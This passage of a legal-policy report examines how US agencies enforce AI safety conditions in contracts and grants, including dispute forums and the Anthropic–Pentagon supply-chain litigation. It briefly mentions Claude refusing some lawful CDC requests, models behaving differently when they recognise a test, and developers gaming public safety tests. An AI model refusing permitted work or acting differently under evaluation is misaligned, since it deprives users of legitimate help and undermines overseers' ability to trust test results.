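
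A developer can also argue that the regulation behind a clause is unlawful. According to *Shining Light on Loper Bright*, the Federal Circuit held in *Boeing v. United States* that a contractor can make this argument in a contract case in the Court of Federal Claims, instead of suing in a district court under the APA.

### Appeals under a grant

The Contract Disputes Act covers procurement, not grants. A grantee can first object to the agency's action, and any further appeal depends on the agency. At the Department of Health and Human Services, a major funder of AI research, the Departmental Appeals Board can review disallowed costs and terminations for breaking an award's terms. The grantee normally has 30 days to appeal. Under the Pentagon's grant regulations, a recipient has 90 days to appeal a grants officer's decision to an official the agency has chosen to hear appeals. Some agencies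 have no comparable appeals board.

Grantees used to take many disputes over cancelled awards to federal district courts, which could order an agency to keep paying. Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 made that much harder. Both concerned the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims. That court is generally the only one that can hear such claims above $10,000 (Mondaq's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation*).

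In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court paused an order that had kept teacher-training grants running. It thought the states that sued were really trying to enforce a contractual promise to pay, which would be a matter for the Court of Federal Claims.

*NIH v. American Public Health Association*, which followed in August, concerned more than a thousand research grants that NIH had cancelled under new policies on subjects such as diversity and gender identity. Four justices thought a district court could hear the whole case, and four thought all of it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims (Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After the Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling in NIH*). Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought a district court could review NIH's policy guidance but probably not the cancellations based on it.

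A grantee may need two lawsuits, one to overturn the policy and another to get its money (Mondaq's *Supreme Court Allows NIH Grant Terminations*). It may have to bring them one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims generally can't hear a case while another court is considering a suit over the same facts.

Later rulings have mostly followed this division. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out an order restoring climate grants to cities and nonprofits because the dispute was contractual (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says*, 2026). In June a judge in Washington State reached the same conclusion about the cancellation of a $7 billion solar programme (Riley, *EPA Beats States' $7B Solar Grant Cancellation Suit In Wash*, 2026). District courts can still rule on how agencies read the termination rule, as Judge Talwani did in July in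 a challenge brought by states.

Free-speech claims are the main exception. The Ninth Circuit held that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling University of California researchers' grants because of their viewpoints. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, so two agencies must keep funding $59 million in grants for now (Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*). Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that other circuits remain free to disagree. The Fourth Circuit has already lifted an injunction against the two executive orders at issue in the California case.

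Suppose a university loses an AI grant because its model failed a safety test. If it makes the most common argument, that the model passed, it has a contract dispute for the Court of Federal Claims, which offers a weaker remedy than a district court. If it argues that the agency adopted an unlawful testing policy, it can probably challenge the policy in a district court. It could also go to a district court if it had evidence that the agency used the test as an excuse to punish its researchers' views.

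That court can award damages but ordinarily can't restart a grant (Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims*), and it can't give preliminary relief to keep the money coming (Notice & Comment). By the time the university won, its research team might have taken other jobs. Even damages are uncertain, because the court's judges have disagreed about whether a grant counts as a contract when the government gets no direct benefit from the work.

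### Why the dispute clause matters in an other transaction

According to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), the Tucker Act applies to other transactions, but the Contract Disputes Act and the grant regulations do not. The developer therefore has a right to a decision within 60 days, or to an appeal before a board, only if the agreement grants it. Whether the developer must keep working during a dispute also depends on the agreement, because no statute settles it.

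The right to go to court is also less secure. In one case the government argued that the Court of Federal Claims couldn't review any dispute over an other transaction agreement, and that it was "conceivable" no court could (JD Supra). McDowell calls disputes over performance a "jurisdictional black hole" in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*. She proposes requiring these agreements to include a money-mandating clause, which would make clear that the government owes damages if it breaks the agreement.

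Her concern now looks somewhat overstated. On 18 August 2025 the Court of Federal Claims decided *Spectre v. United States*, in which the company claimed that the government had breached an other transaction agreement (Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs. Procurement Contracts* (2025)). The court ruled for the government, but it treated the case much like any other contract dispute. The docket number indicates that Spectre sued in 2016, about nine years before the decision.

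A good dispute clause would name the person who decides, set a deadline, and specify whether testing and payment continue in the meantime. It might also send disputes to a faster forum, such as the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), which can hear disputes outside the Contract Disputes Act if the agency has an agreement with the board. In a case about the Washington transit authority, the board applied a 60-day limit and held that the authority had breached its contract by missing it (Pillsbury's *ASBCA Takes Contract Dispute Without Jurisdiction*). Without such a clause, the official who penalised the developer may also hear its complaint.

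Companies that want to challenge the award of an other transaction face a similar problem. By 2022, GAO, the Court of Federal Claims and district courts had all dismissed such protests. In August 2022, the Court of Federal Claims agreed to hear one because the agreement was connected to a possible future purchase (Crowell & Moring's *Sometimes, the Court of Federal Claims Does Consider OTA Protests* (2022)). In February 2025, one of its judges went further and called it the "de facto forum" for these protests (Crowell & Moring's *CFC Rejects Government's “Narrow and Oversimplistic View” of Tucker Act Jurisdiction* (2025)). A company objecting to the safety terms of an AI prototype would have its best chance of being heard if the agency planned to buy the finished system.

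### Debarment and exclusion orders

If a company's response to a debarment notice raises a real dispute about the facts, the company can usually bring its own witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. A developer accused of faking test results could therefore question whoever examined its logs. An August 2025 revision of the eligibility rules mostly shortened and simplified the text (Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*).

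If the agency debars the company anyway, the company can sue in a district court under the APA. The judge reviews the agency's record to decide whether the decision was reasonable and lawful. This is harder for the company than a contract appeal, where it would get a fresh hearing. But unlike a contract board, a district court can block the debarment while the case continues.

A supply-chain exclusion order keeps a company or product out of government systems because officials consider it a security risk. Under a 2018 law, the company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, although officials can act first in urgent cases. It then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which can set aside an order that is arbitrary, unlawful or unsupported by the record, some of which may be classified.

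The Pentagon has a separate power to exclude suppliers from sensitive purchases, and can use it in a way that rules out a bid protest. The statute doesn't assign challenges to a particular court, so a company would normally sue in a district court. Anthropic brought two suits over its designation because the government relied on both laws.

### A failed test from result to final judgment

Suppose a contract requires an AI company to pass a hacking test with no more than three harmful responses in 300 trials. The agency counts five. The company says that two of those were harmless and that the model therefore passed. The agency rejects the model and withholds $2 million.

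| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The agency fails the model and withholds payment |
| 1 March 2027 | After seven weeks of talks, the company submits a certified claim |
| 30 April 2027 | The contracting officer denies the claim on the 60th day |
| 14 May 2027 | The company appeals to a board, 11 weeks before the deadline |
| May 2028 | The board holds a hearing, after a year of exchanging evidence |
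| August 2028 | The parties file their last briefs |
| August 2029 | The board issues its decision |
| December 2029 | The losing side appeals to the Federal Circuit |
| May 2031 | The Federal Circuit rules |

Legal deadlines determine some of these dates, and the rest are estimates. The table assumes a year from the last briefs to the decision because boards aim for that, according to PilieroMazza's *How the Boards of Contract Appeals Work and Why It Matters*, but contractors have reported waits of one to three years. The 17 months for the last stage is a rough estimate based on one case, the Federal Circuit's *David Boland, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2026), whose docket number suggests that the appeal began around January 2025.

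On this schedule, the company waits 31 months for the board's decision and 52 months for a final one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, about three months apart. At that pace, a developer would release about ten more models before the board ruled and about 17 before the case ended. Whether the original model was safe enough to use would have stopped mattering to the agency long before then.

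The decision would still determine who gets the $2 million. If the company won before the board and the interest rate averaged 4 per cent, it would also get nearly $200,000 in interest. A large developer could easily wait for the money, but a small one might have to accept a poor settlement.

A company disputing $100,000 or less can ask for an accelerated procedure, which takes about 180 days. Suppose the company in the example paid $90,000 for a second test to prove its point and claimed only that cost. If the contracting officer again took 60 days, the company could have a ruling on the grading about eight months after submitting the claim. A 120-day procedure is available for disputes of $50,000 or less, or $150,000 or less for a small business, but neither side can appeal the result except in cases of fraud.

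Mediation is probably the best option for a dispute like this one. Covington reports that all 80 ASBCA appeals that went to mediation or a similar process in fiscal year 2025 were resolved. Both sides had to agree to take part, so these cases were probably easier to settle. The ASBCA sometimes mediates before the company has submitted a claim. In the example, the two sides could have asked for a mediator in January 2027 and had an independent expert grade the two disputed answers while the agency was still deciding whether to use the model.

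## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the most heavily litigated dispute over an AI contract, the developer set the conditions and the government objected. Anthropic wanted to keep two usage restrictions on its Claude models, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which reached opposite results. Both cases bear on how much pressure the government can put on a developer that won't accept its terms, though neither concerned a government safety condition.

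### From agreement to exclusion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

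That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

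The disagreement became public over the next few weeks. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press reported both sides' positions. The Pentagon was also unhappy that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The evidence for this complaint was thin. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a Pentagon software supplier, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

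At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

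President Trump announced the exclusion on social media on the afternoon of the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two statutes. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

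Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice. He emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's main argument was about who controls military operations. Hegseth said that the President and the American people should decide how the armed forces act, not "unelected tech executives". A supplier that forbids lawful uses gains some power over those decisions without answering to voters. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. A unit under attack might not have time to call.

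The Pentagon's other concern was reliability. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which showed that a refusal could interrupt lawful government work. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. At a hearing in July 2026, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). It therefore has to rely partly on trust in the company that trained the model.

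Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do. Officials can lawfully obtain scattered records about people, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions. A promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent that. Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

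Both sides could reasonably refuse a deal, since the Pentagon didn't have to buy Claude with restrictions it disliked and Anthropic didn't have to sell it without them. Nobody disputed in court that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another vendor. The lawsuits were about whether it could also stop other companies from using Claude in their government work.

In the Pentagon's four-page written justification for going further, Michael wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

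The government then relied on a narrower risk: that testing could miss a hidden change in a future model. This risk is real, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes but different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

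| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
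| Possible effect | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "Deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation, among others |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Both statutes required the Secretary to find that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

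### The California ruling

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the two social media directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his powers and dismissed some claims against individual agencies.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by a hostile party, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract talks. The government argued that a supplier hostile enough to attack the Pentagon in the press might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing to support that inference. She reasoned that if asking difficult questions and insisting on contract terms made a vendor an adversary, the statute's limits would be meaningless.

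She also found that Hegseth hadn't followed the required procedure. He stated that less intrusive measures weren't available, but the record didn't show that anyone had considered any. By law, his notices to Congress had to discuss the alternatives, but they didn't mention any. One alternative was to end the Pentagon's use of Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Amodei had offered.

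The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. It asked Lin not to treat the post as a final order. She refused because a company reading the post would reasonably have thought that it could lose its military contracts.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin thought Michael's memo was strong evidence for Anthropic because it said the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also noted that nobody at the Pentagon had called the two restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place.

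The government replied that it would have made the same decision because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing in public. Lin rejected this, partly because the government had said in its own filings that the Pentagon worried about hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. That would mean Anthropic couldn't have avoided exclusion just by signing. Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own contractors, but Lin held that the ban went beyond contract management because it reached private business between other companies. She would have ruled for Anthropic even under that more lenient standard.

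Finally, Lin held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by excluding it without advance notice or a chance to respond. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Pentagon's listing of the manufacturer Hesai as a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government must normally warn a company, share its unclassified evidence and consider a written reply before labelling the company a security risk. A reply would have been useful here because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models.

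### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

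The April order let the Pentagon keep removing Claude under section 4713, although Lin had blocked the other designation. The order mattered more than most temporary rulings because the 180 days for removal ran out at the start of September, before the judges reached their final decision, despite the fast schedule they had set.

The same D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

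#### The Katsas majority

Katsas's argument depended on his definition of "manipulate", which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Katsas took "deny" to mean refusing to grant or allow something. He reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, it controls the product's operation in a way that denies the government some uses, so manipulation was a "certainty" and not only a risk.

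On this reading, Anthropic's reasons don't matter. Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but he held that the statute is about what a supplier does to a product. He accepted that Lin's reading of section 3252 was reasonable, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility. Section 4713 covers "any person" and doesn't require hostility.

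The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures weren't available. According to National Law Review, the majority thought the Pentagon could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic argued that the designation damaged its reputation more than an ordinary termination would have. The majority replied that the Pentagon could have voiced the same security concerns when ending a contract, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

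The majority held that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. It rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public statements. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with it.

#### The Henderson dissent

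Henderson had called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Her dissent addressed only the meaning of the statute. She read "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the phrase covers only deceptive and subversive acts of the same kind. The legislative history supported her reading, because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors".

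She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a supply-chain risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. This would be true even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor had been open about it.

The statute's wording gives each side some support. The same list includes "extract data", which doesn't specify a motive, and in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary". But under the majority's definition, almost every commercial AI model is a supply-chain risk, because developers train nearly all of them to refuse something. The only remaining limits would be the findings the Secretary must make about necessity and alternatives, which the majority reviewed with considerable deference. Henderson's reading gives the law a clearer purpose.

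#### Different conclusions from the same events

The difference between the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation and due process, which depend on the Constitution.

The courts ruled differently partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin had to consider the two social media posts, which contained insults and a ban on unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion under section 4713, which was narrower and easier to connect to a security concern.

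The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic had criticised it in public. The majority in Washington took this as a sign that the criticism hadn't bothered the Pentagon much. Lin thought it suggested that officials didn't really consider the company dangerous, and that they wanted to punish it publicly before making a deal.

The order of events favours the government in one respect, because Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract term. He didn't demand that Anthropic stop talking to the press. But Michael's memo, written to justify the decision, repeatedly cited the company's public statements. The Pentagon most likely acted because of both the contract term and the public statements. If so, Anthropic's retaliation claim depends on whether the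 Pentagon would have imposed the same penalty on a company that refused quietly, and there is no such company to compare.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government excluded Anthropic. It accepted a term allowing any lawful use, but says the deal preserves the two limits Anthropic wanted. The companies' positions differ less in practice than the penalty on Anthropic suggests, and in one respect OpenAI has more control.

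| | Anthropic before the exclusion | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses the developer could forbid | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | No free-standing right in the published excerpt, in Jessica Tillipman's reading |
| How the Pentagon gets the model | From Anthropic or through a contractor | Only on cloud infrastructure |
| Control after deployment | No power to see prompts, change the model or shut it down | "Full discretion" over a safety stack that includes classifiers |
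| If the government crosses a line | Anthropic could rely only on its contract | OpenAI says it could terminate if the government breaks the law |

Anthropic had a contractual right to forbid the two uses but no technical means of stopping them once the Pentagon had the model. Its dedicated government models included a feature that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the feature couldn't block anything. OpenAI gave the Pentagon broader legal permission but kept more technical control. If OpenAI's classifiers can block a request during an operation, they could cause an interruption like the one Michael feared from Anthropic.

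OpenAI's safety stack would also seem to fit Katsas's definition of manipulation, because the company uses it to control what the product does. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI accepted its right to every lawful use, so the Pentagon would have a contractual basis for complaint if a classifier blocked one. The strength of that answer depends on the unpublished terms on which of the two provisions takes precedence.

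Amodei dismissed the deal in a leaked memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI, a rival, had just taken over some of Anthropic's business, so his view isn't independent evidence.

### How contractors and the industry reacted

Other companies had to respond to the exclusion before any court ruled on it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed to the company's strong growth that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then.

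Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had lost contracts and had to redesign products without clear guidance. In Washington, Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The opinion lists only one outside brief for the government, filed by a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

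The section 4713 exclusion still applies to contractors, and National Law Review advises them to treat it as an active requirement despite Anthropic's victory in California. A contract clause forbids them from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It isn't clear whether that covers, for example, an accounting program built on Claude that a company uses for all its business. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid this uncertainty, so the narrower exclusion could have some of the effect of Hegseth's original ban.

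Contractors have also been asked to certify that they don't use Claude. Signing is risky because a company may not know which models its software suppliers use.

Lawyers and trade groups worry most about how far the majority's reasoning extends. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. National Law Review argues that the Pentagon could now treat either company as a supply-chain risk. CCIA describes the 2018 law, in its new form, as a potentially coercive procurement tool. The Pentagon would still have to justify each exclusion on national security grounds, so it is unlikely to exclude a vendor over a billing clause. But the threat alone could affect negotiations, because few companies could afford to challenge it in court.

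### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026) supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

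Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, opposed a rehearing and used Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI against the company. The government filed its own opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

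That is hard to reconcile with the panel's statement in April that the questions were novel and difficult. Anyone who challenges an exclusion under the 2018 law has to use this court, so the decision governs every such case unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts reject most requests for a full-court rehearing.

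In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin replaced the temporary injunction with a permanent one in August. Axios expected the government to appeal that too, but National Law Review, writing after the September ruling, reported no further action in the case. A successful appeal would restore the section 3252 designation. Even if an appeal failed, the section 4713 exclusion would remain, so Anthropic needs to win its case in Washington to resume Pentagon work.

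### Consequences for safety conditions

The rulings do not change the government's ordinary power to insist on safety conditions. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, and the D.C. Circuit gave it even more discretion. An agency can therefore refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees to test it for hacking risks, and can buy from a competitor instead.

The D.C. Circuit's decision also gives agencies a stronger threat in such negotiations, though not for every safety condition. If a developer refused to run hacking tests on its software-writing model, the refusal wouldn't change how the product works, so it wouldn't obviously be manipulation even on Katsas's reading. An agency would have a better argument if the developer insisted on replacing the model without notice, because the replacement could behave differently.

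The same reasoning could undermine safety measures. A civilian agency might require the developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with hacking. If the Pentagon wanted the model for lawful cyber operations, it could treat that refusal as a supply-chain risk. The developer could avoid the conflict by building a separate military version, as Anthropic did with some of its restrictions, but a smaller company might not be able to afford one. The civilian agency could make such a conflict less likely by stating in the award which customers and uses the refusal applies to.

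Lin's ruling is a warning to agencies about how they enforce conditions. If a developer skips a required test and also criticises the agency in the press, the agency can still penalise the breach, but its records should describe the missing test and leave out the criticism. It should give the developer the evidence and a chance to reply, and record why a milder remedy wouldn't work. A district court's decision doesn't bind other judges, and the D.C. Circuit was much more forgiving, but an agency can't be sure which approach a court will take in its own case.

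Neither court considered whether the government could force a developer to accept a safety duty outside a contract. Hegseth raised that possibility when he mentioned the Defense Production Act, but he never used the Act. The courts also had no reason to decide how an agency can prove that a model failed a test or how large a penalty the agency can impose.

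## Proposed ways to enforce conditions and settle disputes

Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to make safety conditions on AI funding easier to enforce. Other ideas, such as performance bonds and standing dispute panels, come from construction, defence and space contracts, as does the evidence about how well they work. An agency could adopt some of these ideas in its next award, but others need a new law.

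### Passing a safety review before getting contracts

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked President Trump to give federal contracts only to leading AI developers whose models had passed a safety review. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, write the tests, which would cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To be eligible for contracts, a developer would have to complete the tests before releasing a model and get a "greenlight" for the release.

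The rules would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers these thresholds to ones based on the model itself, because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it gets. The thresholds would also exempt small firms.

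Because a large developer could give up its contracts and release the model anyway, the group would add duties that don't depend on contracts. The government would use the Defense Production Act to make developers report on hacking and weapons risks, and Congress would create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties. For a company like Google, which earns very little of its revenue from the government, these additions would matter more than the contracts.

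The government could also misuse the review by failing a company it was quarrelling with, so the group wants reviewers to step aside if their part of the government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. This could affect Anthropic, which is suing the Pentagon. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and its director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. If the rule treated the Pentagon as a single body, someone else would have to review Anthropic's models. The letter doesn't propose an appeal for a developer that fails the review.

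Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review designed with the companies under review wouldn't be independent, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Making contracts depend on the review's result would add a consequence. Independence is harder to secure because most of the people who can test these models work for the companies that make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests adding academics and independent research organisations.

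The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could become a condition of government business even without a general mandate. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that an agency can require bidders to take part or give extra credit to those that do. She expects extra credit to turn into a requirement over time, as happened with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. FedRAMP began as White House guidance, soon became a practical necessity for selling these services to agencies, and later became law.

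She is concerned because the review's standard is classified. A developer has no right to see its assessment and no remedy under the order. It could protest the terms of a solicitation, but probably couldn't challenge the classified standard behind them.

Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors to apply it. The NSA would contribute information about threats in a classified annex. Developers could game a fully public test, so the questions, attack methods and detailed scoring rules would stay confidential. Using several assessors would avoid giving one institution early access to every advanced model, since that institution would be an attractive target for theft and lobbying.

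The Federation of American Scientists paper on the same order proposes that outside research centres do the testing and cleared federal agencies make the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the models. This plan would be easier to arrange than Tillipman's, but developers would learn more about what they had to do under hers. Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI would need far more money and staff to carry out her plan.

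### Safety criteria in grant competitions

For grants, the most detailed plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo written for the administration that took office in 2025. Applicants would disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for risky uses. Agencies would state their AI criteria plainly in the funding notice and put AI experts on the panels that choose recipients. Agencies would also share information about applicants' past audits and penalties.

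After making an award, agencies would monitor how recipients used AI. Congress could require agencies to cut off money after repeated or egregious breaches of AI terms. Where the law allows, agencies could also claw back money and put recipients on ban lists. To show why monitoring matters, the memo cites the Justice Department's grants for predictive policing. Recipients had to obey civil rights laws, but senators found that the department hadn't checked whether their use of AI complied.

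These steps could deter good applicants and overload grant offices that have few AI specialists. The Federation of American Scientists would limit the burden by asking little about routine uses and offering help to less established developers. The White House budget office, OMB, would arrange for experts to advise several agencies. Sharing experts makes sense because a small grant office may need one only a few times a year.

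The mandatory cut-off is riskier because an official who knows that a second violation will end a valuable project has a reason not to record it. A required funding cut of, say, 10 per cent would be easier to impose, and Congress could keep the full cut-off for deliberate breaches.

The memo also suggests that agencies consider dispute procedures for the grantees they penalise, but doesn't describe any. Grantees need these procedures more than contractors do, because some agencies have no appeals board and the courts have divided grant cases among themselves.

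### Security, audits and the burden of proof

*Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) suggested that the government require good security and auditing from any frontier developer that wants a contract. The three were researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but wrote in a personal capacity. Developers would assess a model's risks before training and before release, follow a recognised cybersecurity standard, and have an internal audit team with some independence. They also said outside evaluators shouldn't earn more for a favourable result or sell the developer other services.

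One proposal would apply the same rules across the government, for example through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It was meant as a middle ground between voluntary and mandatory standards, because most leading developers would want government business. But rules about how a company runs all its frontier work go beyond the product an agency is buying, so a court that follows the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on the vaccine mandate for federal contractors could strike them down.

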